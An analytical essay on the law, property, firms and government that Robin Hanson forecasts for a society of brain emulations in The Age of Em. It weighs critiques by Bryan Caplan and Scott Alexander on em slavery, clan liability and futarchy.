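# Law, property and government in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

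## The world Hanson assumes and how he reasons about it

*The Age of Em* (2016), by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts a society in which brain emulations do nearly all the work. A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain and so behaves as that person would. The book covers engineering, love and religion, but a good part of it concerns institutions, such as who may copy a mind, how courts and firms deal with the copies, and how a city counts their votes. Hanson broadly argues that law, property, firms and government would continue in altered form, even though they all developed around people with one body and one life each. The economist Bryan Caplan and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander have both criticized parts of his reasoning, and how much their criticisms matter for institutions depends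 on exactly what he assumes.

### What an em is

In his talk *The Age of Em*, a lecture version of the book, Hanson names three technologies that engineers would need: a way to scan one brain finely enough to see which cells connect to which, a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and cheap parallel computers to run the models. He likens the job to moving an old program onto a new computer by writing an emulator for the old machine, since the programmer need not understand the program. Without that understanding, nobody could do much to redesign an em. An operator can start it, stop it, copy it, erase it, change its speed and make a limited set of tweaks, but cannot combine one person's musical skill with another's memories.

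Copying matters most for institutions. An em can be copied onto blank hardware, producing two ems that share the same memories and habits but have different experiences from then on. The copy needs no childhood or training. Ems can also pay to run faster, and Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of subjective time, meaning time as the em experiences it, therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range, and an em short of money can stretch its savings over centuries by running slowly. Storage is cheap enough that ems could save an archive copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. An accident would then erase only a few minutes of memory, and a version of a worker saved years earlier could start running again.

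Hanson was already considering the legal problems of copying people in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the futurist magazine *Extropy* that contains an early form of the book's ideas. "Upload" was his word for an em at the time. He asked, "Which copies should be punished for the crimes of any one of them?" and remarked that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification.

### From copying to subsistence wages

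The economic argument comes from the same essay. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload and does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Since the copy can practise law from its first minute, that depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could start out in debt for its own hardware and still be glad to exist, so lenders can finance copies without any gift from the original. But each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage slightly. Copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest level that she and her copies will accept.

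Wages fall even if most uploads refuse to be copied, as long as a few agree and cannot conspire to keep wages up. In contract law, for example, copies of one woman take a large share of the jobs, and other lawyers lose theirs even as the total number of contract lawyers rises.

Hanson concedes that few people who would make productive uploads would work today for a wage near the cost of hardware, but he expects selection to change this. Investors lend to capable people who value life even when it is hard, and those people multiply until the reluctant are a small part of the population. In the book he estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers know 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of what it costs to rent an em's hardware and utilities. This is the scenario's subsistence wage. Ems who earn it need not go hungry or fall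 ill, and they can live in handsome virtual surroundings, because those take little computing. They lack leisure, however, with perhaps twelve working hours in a subjective day.

If ems can be copied cheaply, downward pressure on wages seems hard to avoid. The argument is weakest on politics, since someone might stop the copying. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could prevent it, but thinks this would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

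Competition also favors copies of a few humans. Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex gives the example of an employer who fills a thousand programming jobs with copies of one very smart, very hard-working programmer instead of finding a thousand good ones. All the ems that descend from one original human make up a clan, and in the book most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. (In the lecture Hanson speaks of a few hundred.) If ems number in the trillions, as Alexander reads the forecast, the leading clans would have billions of members each, all with the same childhood. Hanson expects such groups to become units of finance, liability and politics.

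Most of the work in this economy is done by spurs, which are copies made for a short task, usually of less than a subjective day, and then ended or retired. An ordinary em must sleep and take time off, while a spur starts rested and finishes before it needs to do either. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, though whatever the spur would have learned is lost. He infers that many spur tasks would last about an hour from research on mental fatigue, which found that performance falls by about 0.1% per minute. In his lecture, he describes a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour working days. Each day a thousand copies of the plumber each did one two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day.

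Hanson expects spurs to accept their end much as a party-goer might accept losing all memory of an evening to a drug. They would see it as the same person waking up tomorrow, minus a few hours. He expects this because ems who hold this view get along in a competitive world, while ems who regard every ending as a death will seldom volunteer to make spurs. He does not claim that the view is philosophically correct.

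### Speed and growth

Such an economy could grow very fast. Factories already make machines quickly, but extra machines add little without extra workers, who take decades to raise. That limit disappears once factories can make workers too. Hanson estimates the pace of growth in two ways. First, machine shops and factories now need about one to three months to produce their own mass in similar machines, and he expects innovation to shorten this. Second, he extrapolates from history. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then 67-fold. A jump to monthly doubling would be a 180-fold increase, which falls between the two. Two jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, so the monthly figure is plausible largely because the factory estimate is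 close to it. Reasoning similarly from past eras, Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it.

That is a long time for ems. The typical em in the scenario is a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed and so experiences two calendar years as two thousand years. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that he chose this speed because an em would live through roughly a subjective century while the economy doubles once, and a mind stays flexible enough to compete with younger ones for about that long. A slower em's job would change in mid-career. For a kilo-em, a lawsuit that took one calendar year would last ten times as long as its career.

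### How Hanson forecasts

The core of the argument hardly changed in the twenty-two years between the essay and the book. The essay already includes falling wages, loans for copies, families of copies and a warning against treating uploads as property. Its numbers are rougher. An example upload runs at about 260 times human speed, and in one scenario a few dozen early uploads fill almost every kind of job. The 2016 book covers cities, firms, law and government in far more detail, and the revised 2018 paperback adds four sections, with 18% more text and 42% more citations.

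Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, then applies the standard results of one academic field after another to a world that contains them. When he must pick a value for something, he picks the most likely one, or one simple enough to allow further analysis. In the lecture he compares this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost, and admits that when a question gets complicated he moves on to the next. He describes the settled em era and skips the transition, when people would be anxious and harder to predict. He relies most on supply and demand, assuming many buyers and sellers and little regulation, in a world where "no one's in charge."

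Supply and demand analysis assumes that owners can sell, borrowers repay, and some authority enforces their agreements. Hanson therefore assumes property and contract from the start, and he can show how copying would reshape them more easily than he can show that they would survive. He argues for their survival separately, from self-interest and historical comparison. Alexander notices a different bias in Hanson's reasoning. Hanson often infers that because the em world is more competitive, it will converge on efficient institutions, including the prediction markets he has promoted for decades. Alexander, who admired the book, calls it a manifesto, among other things.

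Hanson claims only modest confidence. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. If the analysis were worthless whenever the assumptions failed, these figures would suggest about a one-in-three chance that they hold, though this inference is rough because both figures are minimums. Alexander accepts that this does not seem overconfident, but he still finds the level of detail odd, such as the two pages on how ems would swear. He also disputes Hanson's example of a successful forecaster, John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 predicted what life would be like a century later. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

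On the economics site Econlib (2016), Caplan granted the technology for the sake of argument but said that Hanson's reasoning from it was not very rigorous. In another Econlib post (2016), he argued that Hanson claims to set aside the philosophy of mind yet gives about 2% of the book to biological humans, when a truly agnostic author would have given them about half. The point has some force for institutions, since a legal system that treated ems as machines would be very different from one that treated them as people.

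Hanson insists that he describes this world and does not recommend it. When Caplan pressed him about his values in an exchange at Econlib (2016), he replied that he presents himself in the book "as an expert on facts, not on values". He still rated a future that reaches the em stage at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and one in which humans never build any AI at 2. The book also goes beyond forecasting. In its last part, Hanson judges the em world favourably by utilitarian standards and recommends policies, including mixing em and human institutions. A reader can find the forecasts sound while rejecting these judgments and recommendations, or the reverse.

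### Ems before AI

Hanson's assumption that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive looks less plausible now than when he wrote the book. His scenario uses that assumption to allow a substantial period when em labour is in high demand. As evidence, he informally asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time towards human-level ability. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration, and at that rate the whole distance takes two to four centuries. Hanson expected ems sooner, in roughly a century. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within fifty years and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked a single neuroscientist about brain scanning. He added that engineers tend to build their own kind of machine before they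 can copy the biological one, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that did not flap its wings. Hanson's fallback, which he gave on The Jim Rutt Show, is that if ems are best at some substantial share of job tasks, the scenario holds for those tasks, with other software doing the rest.

By late 2026 AI was well ahead of brain emulation, which Hanson had assumed would come first. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (2026) describes the turmoil among mathematicians after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Furman, in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the thirty-five staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly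 on brain emulation, and found that no method had yet recorded a whole brain, neuron by neuron and spike by spike, in any organism. Researchers have since mapped every neuron in the male fruit fly's brain, as the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports. But a wiring map is not an em, and Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) responded to public excitement by explaining that nobody has uploaded a fly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation and says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, whereas Hanson's clans need the skills of particular people. Hanson's analysis is conditional, so one can examine it without believing that the condition will come true. Who is liable for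 a copy's debts, or how many votes a clan should have, depends on copying, speed and storage, regardless of when ems arrive or what else can do their work. His claims about wages are more vulnerable, because AI that cost less to run than an em's hardware could leave ems with no wages.

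## Who may make a copy, who owns it, and how courts treat it

### Making a copy

In Hanson's scenario, an em who is asked to be copied can find out about the copy's job, location and friends before deciding. An em who agrees should be willing to take any of the resulting roles, because each copy learns which one it has only after the split. Usually one copy keeps the old job and the others take new ones. Unlike a human child, who never agreed to be born, a new em remembers agreeing to exist on these terms when it could still have ended up in any of the roles.

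Under one possible legal regime, an em can veto its own copying, and Hanson remarks that ems with such a veto feel a stronger ownership of their existence. He does not predict that every em will have one. Some ems might allow anyone to copy and run them, other people might own ems as slaves and copy them at will, and a government able to monitor everyone's hardware might forbid most copying. Hanson leaves the choice of regime open because the rest of his forecast depends mainly on people creating ems for jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware. That assumption may be enough for economics, but it leaves almost every legal question unsettled, because the regime determines whether a copy is a party to a contract or the goods being sold.

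Loans complicate matters even where the veto holds. In Hanson's 1994 example, the original keeps her paintings, her spouse and her job, so a copy who borrows to pay for its own hardware has no collateral. Hanson suggested that a lender could refuse credit to any upload with a copy who had defaulted on purpose, or could lend to a whole family of copies at once. He added that the law would have to permit such terms. Either way, one em would bear the consequences of what another did because they used to be the same person.

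A veto also does little to protect an em who cannot keep its own data secure. In his 1994 essay, Hanson already worried about mind-theft, in which someone takes and runs a copy of an em without its consent. Pirates who got hold of one copy could make millions more and torture them into working in hidden corners, without leaving a physical trace. He thought uploads might therefore refuse to travel as data without strong cryptography, and might prefer bodies with skulls that self-destruct when someone breaks in. In the book he adds the fears of exposed secrets and lost investments. He is fairly confident about the defences, though, and in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he points to operating-system kernels that engineers can prove secure and to systems that limit what each part of a program can reach. Caplan, in *Hanson's Predictions*, asks why computer viruses would not trouble ems as germs trouble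 people. The tools Hanson cites would stop many attacks, but they do less about a dishonest employee who already has access, and a thief who succeeds once can keep making copies.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the further a legal minimum wage was above the market wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it by secretly copying themselves. He said that stopping them might take draconian enforcement.

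### Ending a copy

Hanson compares the end of an em to the deletion of software. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes him as saying that erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss, while deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small one. A law that took this view would presumably grade the killing of an em by how much memory and skill was lost, and deleting a spur at the end of a task it had agreed to would not be a crime. The hard case is a spur that remembers agreeing but has since changed its mind, because courts today do not hold people to a promise to die. Spurs in the scenario can retire instead of ending, and slow retirement is cheap, so a court could offer them that option.

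Hanson expects that ems will usually have a right to suicide. This right alone would protect an em less than it protects a human, because an employer with an archived copy could start the em again. The em would lose only its memories since the copy was made. To escape a bad job through suicide, an em would also need a right to have its archived copies erased.

Disputes about what the dead wanted should be easier to settle. *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, notes that a court could ask a retired or archived em directly. If the em had been erased, the court could ask a surviving close copy. The copy would know the em's character better than any human relative could, but it may have a stake in the answer, for instance as an heir. An archived em knows nothing of what happened after it was stored, and once awake it may have views about returning to storage.

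### When one copy does harm

In his 1994 essay, Hanson asked which copies to punish for one copy's crime, and he tentatively answered in a footnote. Courts could hold all copies responsible for the actions of any one, and punish them by fine where possible. Copy families could then use insurance to remove the risk that each member poses to the others. He called this approach viable, though perhaps not optimal.

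As an invented example, suppose a family has 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing 50,000 in damage. The family's expected cost is 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 50,000 = 5,000 a year, or 5 per copy. If the copies share liability, they owe nothing in roughly nine years out of ten. In the remaining years, usually one copy causes damage and each owes 50. Insurance turns this into a steady premium of 5 plus the insurer's costs. If only the guilty copy were liable, it would owe the full 50,000, which an em near a subsistence wage could hardly ever pay, and the victim would probably get very little. Shared liability also helps with spurs, since a spur who commits a crime and ends the same evening leaves nobody to sue except its relatives.

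The arithmetic assumes that copies misbehave independently, but they may not. They share a temperament and most of their memories, so whatever provokes one could provoke them all. If there were instead a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all 1,000 did the damage together, the expected cost would still be 5,000 a year, but when it happened the insurer would owe 50 million at once. Insurance also weakens the reason to be careful, because a member who pays 5 whatever it does will take precautions only if the insurer or the clan is watching.

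Fines also don't settle who was to blame. A copy who split off a year before the crime had no part in it, while one who split off an hour afterwards remembers committing it. If the plan was older than the split, every copy once intended the crime, including those who later decided against it. With the phrase "when possible", Hanson concedes that some crimes call for more than money, and collective responsibility is much harder to defend in those cases. Few people would accept locking up 999 ems because the thousandth committed a murder. Even if only the murderer went to prison, the law would have to define a year. Ten calendar years would feel like less than four days to an em running at a thousandth of human speed, and like ten thousand years to one running at a thousand times human speed.

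### Evidence and policing

Em courts would have better evidence of what a defendant intended. Investigators could start an archive copy of the defendant saved just before the event and find out what it knew and intended. Ems could also read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activation, and *Rules* suggests that even this would help courts detect pain, intent and lies. A court might also test for unconscious bias by showing two spurs of the same manager the same job application, with only the applicant's clan changed, and comparing their decisions.

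These methods need some care, because the archived em has not yet committed the crime, so interrogators would be questioning someone who is arguably innocent, and a copy in a strange room may guess what is going on. Hanson expects ems to spend some time in simulations they cannot tell from reality, and to become especially loyal and reliable whenever their situation seems unusual. That would discourage crime, but it would also make character tests less informative, because an em who suspected a test would behave well.

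Hanson proposes police spurs to reconcile searches with privacy. A police officer makes a copy, which enters an isolated system and examines someone's private records in as much detail as it likes. If the copy finds no violation, it ends, and outsiders learn only that it found none. A related device, the safe, is a sealed computation that releases only a minimal answer, so one em can persuade another without revealing a secret. Each em puts a spur inside. One spur explains everything to the other, which then sends out a single yes or no, indicating roughly whether its original would agree if it knew the facts.

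Both devices would protect privacy better than a human search, since a human officer cannot forget on request, but the protection would be incomplete. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, so somebody has to limit the questions. Harmless searches would also remove a practical limit on law enforcement. Police now don't look for many petty offences because doing so would be costly and intrusive, but a government with police spurs could enforce every rule it had, good or bad.

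In an em court, the "reasonable person" whose beliefs and expectations set the legal standard would probably be an em. That em might routinely save an archive before a risky job, or notice in a second what takes a human several minutes, so biological humans could be judged careless by a standard they cannot meet. Hanson also thinks that some present rules, such as those against hearsay and against statistical inferences about groups, exist partly to shield courts from coalition politics, and that em law may need stronger ones because clans make strong coalitions. The rule against group inferences would exclude useful evidence, since the record of a thousand near-identical copies is far more informative about a defendant than any human group statistic.

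### Reforms that depend on better law

Hanson says that if em law becomes more efficient, it may rely less on prison and more on blackmail, negative liability, gambled lawsuits and betting markets on how courts will rule. He had already promoted some of these ideas for human courts.

Hanson proposes making small lawsuits worthwhile by letting victims gamble their claims. In *Double or Nothing Lawsuits*, a neighbour drives a truck through someone's living room and causes $50,000 of damage, so a suit is worth bringing even if it costs each side $10,000. But nobody sues over a noisy party that did $50 worth of harm, so the law does nothing to discourage noisy parties. *Double Or Nothing Lawsuits, Ten Years On* proposes that the victim take the complaint to an official randomizing office, which cancels it half the time and doubles its value the other half. The victim can keep doubling. After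 ten doublings, the $50 claim has either vanished or, with a chance of 1 in 1,024, become a claim for $51,200. Its expected value is still $50, but the average legal cost per complaint is now only about $10 a side. Ems on low wages would have many small grievances, so the idea suits them. It also leaves a few unlucky defendants with enormous bills, which they could pay only with something like the family insurance of 1994.

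Under negative liability, the reverse of damages, a person who benefits others can claim payment for it. Hanson suggests a similar change for patents, from property to liability, so that anyone could use an invention and pay for it without first getting permission. Legal blackmail would let a person who knew of someone's misconduct demand money for silence, in effect a privately collected fine. Mowshowitz and Hanson debated that proposal for the present world in *Should Blackmail be Legal?*. Among ems, it would add to the reasons to fear mind theft, since a stolen mind contains every secret its owner ever had, and legal blackmail would raise the price of those secrets.

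### Would employers own the workers?

The discussion so far has assumed that the law treats ems as people, but Caplan thinks it would not. His first review asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, uncomplaining workaholics with hardly any private life. Caplan (2016) later argued in full that most humans, and their legal systems, would not see ems as human. Humans would at first decide, out of self-interest, which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. For an owner who can choose docile minds, the only selfish reason not to use slavery is not knowing what each worker can do. Copying solves this problem, because the owner can run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then demand the same from all the rest under threat of horrible pain. Control would not loosen later, because kindness costs more as the em economy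 grows and docile workers do not rebel. Caplan claims this only for a large majority of ems. He would also welcome the result, since he does not believe that ems would be conscious.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson rejects this starting point. He argues that because the first scans destroy the brain, either the first people scanned expect decent treatment or someone kills them against their will. He imagines volunteers with high incomes at the peak of their careers, in a society that forbids slavery. Caplan (2016) replies that people would treat ems worse than animals, more like characters in a video game, and cites *Twilight Zone* episodes in which sympathy disappears once someone turns out to be a machine. Those episodes are poor evidence of how courts would treat ems. But Hanson's argument about volunteers is also weaker than it seems, because he concedes that the number of people available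 to enslave hardly matters. If the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill every slave job in the economy.

The question is then whether slaves would do the work better or more cheaply. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights that owners have bundled in different ways. Under full control, the owner holds all of these rights and uses pain to force particular actions, as with galley rowers and cotton pickers. Under mixed control, which is more common for domestic slaves and complex jobs, the slave decides many details, is rarely punished and keeps some of the income. A debtor chooses a job and a home but owes a payment. Under ransom, the slave or the slave's associates buy the rights back. Hanson expects full control to be efficient for a few em jobs but inefficient for most, because most will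 need initiative and attention, which slavery damages. For these jobs he thinks that "debt should be good enough." But debt and slavery are less distinct than this suggests. He says that about 0.3% of people today are slaves, mostly in debt bondage, and an em who starts life owing for its hardware would depend heavily on its right to change jobs.

Hanson's evidence about motivation comes from workers who can leave. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical labour, and that nobody gets the best out of the world's most productive people by torturing them. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if an employer tried it, so research on them cannot show what terror does to people who cannot leave. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did very complex work quickly in fear of their lives. This shows that people can do difficult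 work under terror, but the scientists might have done as well or better as free men, and patriotism or ambition may also have driven them.

Caplan argues more convincingly that past owners often added rewards to punishments because they could not tell a lazy slave from a weak one. An owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile would have killed nine in ten. Trials on copies would show what a worker can do at a standard task, but they reveal less where tasks keep changing, as Peter McCluskey objected in a comment on Caplan's post. He added that a human owner who checked once a day would leave fast ems unsupervised for years of their own time. The owner could appoint em overseers, but McCluskey expects em managers to sympathize with their workers much as human managers do.

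Hanson also argues that low wages leave little to gain from owning ems. If an em's work is worth 103 and its hardware costs 100, an owner can take at most 3, and must pay for guards out of that. As he told Gizmodo, "it was higher wages that enticed slavers." The argument weakens as the gap between wages and hardware cost grows. Hanson estimates that wages are within a factor of four of hardware cost, so an em's work could be worth 300, which would leave the owner 200. Slavery could also be common even if owners made little on each em, just as farmers make little on each chicken and still own all the chickens. How common it is would depend on whether a firm with slaves can undersell a firm with free workers. If free ems insist on some leisure and savings, slaves cost less per hour, and Hanson needs his claim about motivation to make up the difference.

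History supports Robin Hanson less than he thinks. He put slaves at about 10% of the population in the American South, but the economist Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) gives shares from at least 25% in Tennessee to as much as 57% in South Carolina. Robin Hanson also says that slave populations usually shrank unless war replenished them, probably because interest rates made raising children a bad investment. Ems need no raising, so this check on slavery would not apply to them.

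### Docility and the five pages

Caplan also claims, less convincingly, that ems would be so docile that they would have little personality. He argues that owners would save money on slaves who obey without being frightened. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could outweigh every other quality only if rebellions were frequent and costly, in which case slaves would be a poor bargain compared with free workers. He also found that psychologists group docility with passivity, which is most strongly associated with neuroticism, a trait that lowers productivity in most jobs. Competition could still favour workers more obedient than today's, but it is much harder to see why it would favour workers with no opinions.

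Caplan had said that at least 90% of the details in *The Age of Em* were wrong if employers would enslave the most robot-like people. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan went through the pages, which came from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and lowered his figure to 80%. Hanson counted 23 quotations in Caplan's audit and excluded four: one quarrel over a word, one that Caplan could not judge and two that he thought Caplan had misread. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted 7 and rejected 12, or 63%. Six of the rejections depended on ems being robot-like, and if those are not counted as errors, the figure drops to 31%.

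Both percentages only count one critic's opinions on five pages, so they don't measure accuracy. The audit is more useful for showing which forecasts fail if Caplan is right. The forecast about clans fails first, because ems who belong to their owners' teams have no reason to organize among themselves. His doubts about city size and innovation depend on other arguments.

### Altered minds

Alexander's objection applies even if nobody owns an em. On Slate Star Codex he imagines employers using the limited mental tweaks that Hanson allows as drugs without side effects. A simulated stimulant could keep a worker constantly focused on the task. Worse, an employer could control the worker's reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure and desire. Alexander considers slavery less abject than that, since a slave can at least want to be elsewhere. He adds that even if 99% of people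 are morally horrified, the em economy can run on copies of the 1% who do not mind.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that ems who think about nothing but work would not be the most productive. He says that breaks raise output even among motivated people, that a wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities, and that workers who attend only to the task in hand often lose out to those who build relationships. He offers no long-term assurances. His reply is fair, at least for early in the era, before much experimenting with tweaks, but it does not address who controls the tweaks. An employer could leave an em's breaks and daydreams alone and still make it love the job or dread leaving. Hanson's main safeguards, the veto over copying and the freedom to change jobs, both rely on an em's consent, and an employer who can adjust what an em wants can obtain that consent at will.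 An em with a right to refuse copying would therefore also need a right to refuse alteration, and would have to use it before the first tweak.

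## How clans, firms and cities are governed

### Clans

An em who earns little more than the cost of its hardware could hardly defend such rights alone, but its clan might. A clan can pay for lawyers, and it can stop supplying workers to an employer who tampers with one of them. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin. Because of that trust, he expects clans to bargain over wages and shop as a group, and to act as units of finance, politics and legal liability. Much of the advantage comes from information. A lender who has seen ten thousand copies of John repay their loans knows a lot about the next one, and a John who negotiates for other Johns already has a good idea of what they would accept.

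Clans could also use their size to raise wages. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that some copy families would decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could charge enough to recover training costs. If only two clans have learned a job, they might hold wages well above the cost of hardware, but with fifty, any clan that overcharged would lose the work. Hanson's forecast of near-subsistence wages depends on the assumption that such limited competition is rare.

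Hanson says less about how a clan would govern itself. In 1994 he thought a large copy family would have obvious candidates to represent it in a legislature, but that some families might fight constantly. In the book he adds that the em world would select for people who govern copies of themselves well. People who work well under a boss with their own temperament would form more successful clans than people who could not stand it. Clans would also try to keep members from arguing or competing with one another. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, imagines a Council of Musks that hears complaints about the power grid and advises Elon Musks on dating Taylor Swifts.

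Clan members who share a childhood can still have different interests. A John who manages a firm and a John who has retired would want different things from the clan's savings, and two Johns who split fifty subjective years ago may have little in common beyond their early memories. If the clan discouraged its members from arguing, it would hide these conflicts without settling them.

### Firms and teams

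Em firms can grow larger than human ones partly because one boss can do the work of many. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) describes a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three levels hold 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 bosses, who spend most of their time in meetings trying to keep one another informed. An em firm could replace all 21 with one em running 21 times faster. The hardware would cost about the same, because cost is proportional to speed, but the meetings among the 21 would no longer be needed. Subordinates would speed up briefly to talk to the boss.

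The fast boss would also age 21 times faster than everyone else. If an em stays competitive for about a subjective century, the firm would go through 21 bosses in a single worker's career. It could start each successor from the same archive copy, but each would have to learn what the previous boss had learned on the job.

Hanson also expects em firms to be better managed, with more specific job roles and more attention to costs than to novelty. He expects them to have higher market shares and lower markups. This combination is unusual, because a firm with a large market share can often charge more, and it requires a few big firms to keep competing hard.

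Employers would often copy whole teams, which protects friendships. If a firm makes fifty copies of one em and three of her best friend, most of the fifty lose their friend, and it is unclear which copies to invite to a party. In the talk, Hanson suggests copying perhaps a hundred or a thousand ems together, including friends and lovers, and later ending or retiring them together. A team would seldom contain two copies of the same person. In the book, he expects that where employers need huge numbers of similar workers, teams will almost never break up and will mostly socialize internally. In niche jobs, colleagues come and go more independently. An em who wants to leave a stable team must give up nearly everyone it knows, which weakens its freedom to change jobs, one of its main protections against a bad employer.

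Firms also have to trust the clans that supply their workers. Hanson expects clans to buy shares in the firms that employ them. A clan that owns a fifth of a firm loses money when its members concentrate on looking good in evaluations, and the firm can teach them its own working style with less fear that the clan will take them elsewhere. The other owners still bear four-fifths of any loss, so much of the clan's incentive to act in the firm's interest has to come from concern for its reputation with future employers.

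Clan loyalty also makes favouritism harder to control. Many of the applicants for a promotion may be copies of the manager if the manager comes from a leading clan, whereas a human manager has only a handful of relatives to favour. Hanson thinks clan nepotism would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is now, and that ems would need strong policies to suppress it. Expert advice is especially vulnerable because people who consult an engineer usually cannot judge the advice. If the engineer is reviewing a bridge that its own clan designed, they can hardly tell whether the advice is biased. Hanson concludes that ems would rely less on abstract professional experts.

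### Decision markets and auctions

Hanson expects em firms, clans and cities to use decision markets, which are betting markets that estimate an outcome given each available decision. These markets reward experts for being right, whatever clan they belong to. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

Suppose a city is considering a new cooling system. It chooses a measure of success, such as the total value of its land a month later, and opens two markets in a contract that pays out that value. Trades in the first market count only if the city adopts the system, and trades in the second count only if it does not. A trader who believes the city would be worth 106 with the system buys in the first market at any lower price, which pushes the price up. If trading ends at 104 in the first market and 101 in the second, the city adopts the system. The exchange then cancels every trade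 in the second market and returns the money, so nobody finds out whether 101 was right. If the land turns out to be worth 107, whoever bought at 104 in the first market gains 3 from whoever sold.

The gap of 3 may not be the effect of the cooling system, because conditional prices can reflect correlation instead of causation. Suppose the council wants a monument that would always lower the city's value by 1. Without it, the city would be worth 110 in good times and 95 in bad. The council privately knows which is coming and will build only in good times. Traders then price the city at 109 with the monument and 95 without it. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who took the difference between them as the monument's effect would conclude that it adds 14.

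The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that the problem persists even if the market makes the decision. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People bet on heads for each coin, and an organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, yet a trader should pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands tails, its price collapses and the trader gets a refund. If it always lands heads, the trader wins. Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs if low prices cancel the bets, because a trader's return cannot depend on what would have happened if the bets had not been cancelled.

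In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the coin example. He describes an experiment in which Bolton Bailey had people trade on the two coins and revealed coin B's nature a day before the close. Traders bid B far above A, although prices were right by the end. Hanson replies that the bias arises only when the market sets a price, new information then comes out, and someone decides after that. A city can avoid this by announcing when it will decide and letting officials trade on what they know. If it is unsure when to decide, it can hold a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. In the monument example, trades by council members would reveal that good times were coming, the prices would move to 109 and 110, and the city would not build.

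This answer works well when the city controls the timing and its officials trade honestly. But an official who can both trade and decide may place a bet and then choose the policy that makes it pay off. Requiring the city to follow the market's result removes that temptation, but it also means no one can overrule a manipulated price.

As a further safeguard, Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve. A reader asked whether the bets would then have to depend on the random rejection. If the city applied the 5% rule to the council's monument, ordinary bets would barely improve. The price without the monument would rise only from 95 to about 95.7, because most rejections would still happen in bad times. Bets that counted only after a random rejection would price the city at 110 and reveal the monument's cost, but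 they would count in only one case in forty, and few traders would tie up money for that.

Real trials have been small, and those reported by 2026 come largely from organizations built around cryptocurrencies. Optimism, a blockchain network, ran one that ended in June 2025. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, traders using play money selected five projects and the network's Grants Council selected five. Each was to receive 100,000 of the network's tokens, to increase the funds held in applications on Optimism and its sister networks. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that after about three months these funds had grown more at the projects the traders selected. But one project accounted for the difference, and the council had ranked it just below its own cutoff. The result also doesn't show that the grants caused the growth, which Optimism treated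 as a separate question, because a market can do well by picking projects that would have grown anyway.

Other trials suggest that attracting enough traders is hard. Members of GnosisDAO, an online organization governed by its token holders, approved an advisory pilot with 99.8% of the votes. Futarchy Labs proposed more than ten users per market as one measure of the pilot's success, but a market that small is easy to manipulate. Decision markets also need careful prices for the losing option, which may attract less trading. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports that in a funding round on the Filecoin network, people traded notably more on which projects would receive the most money than on which would receive the least.

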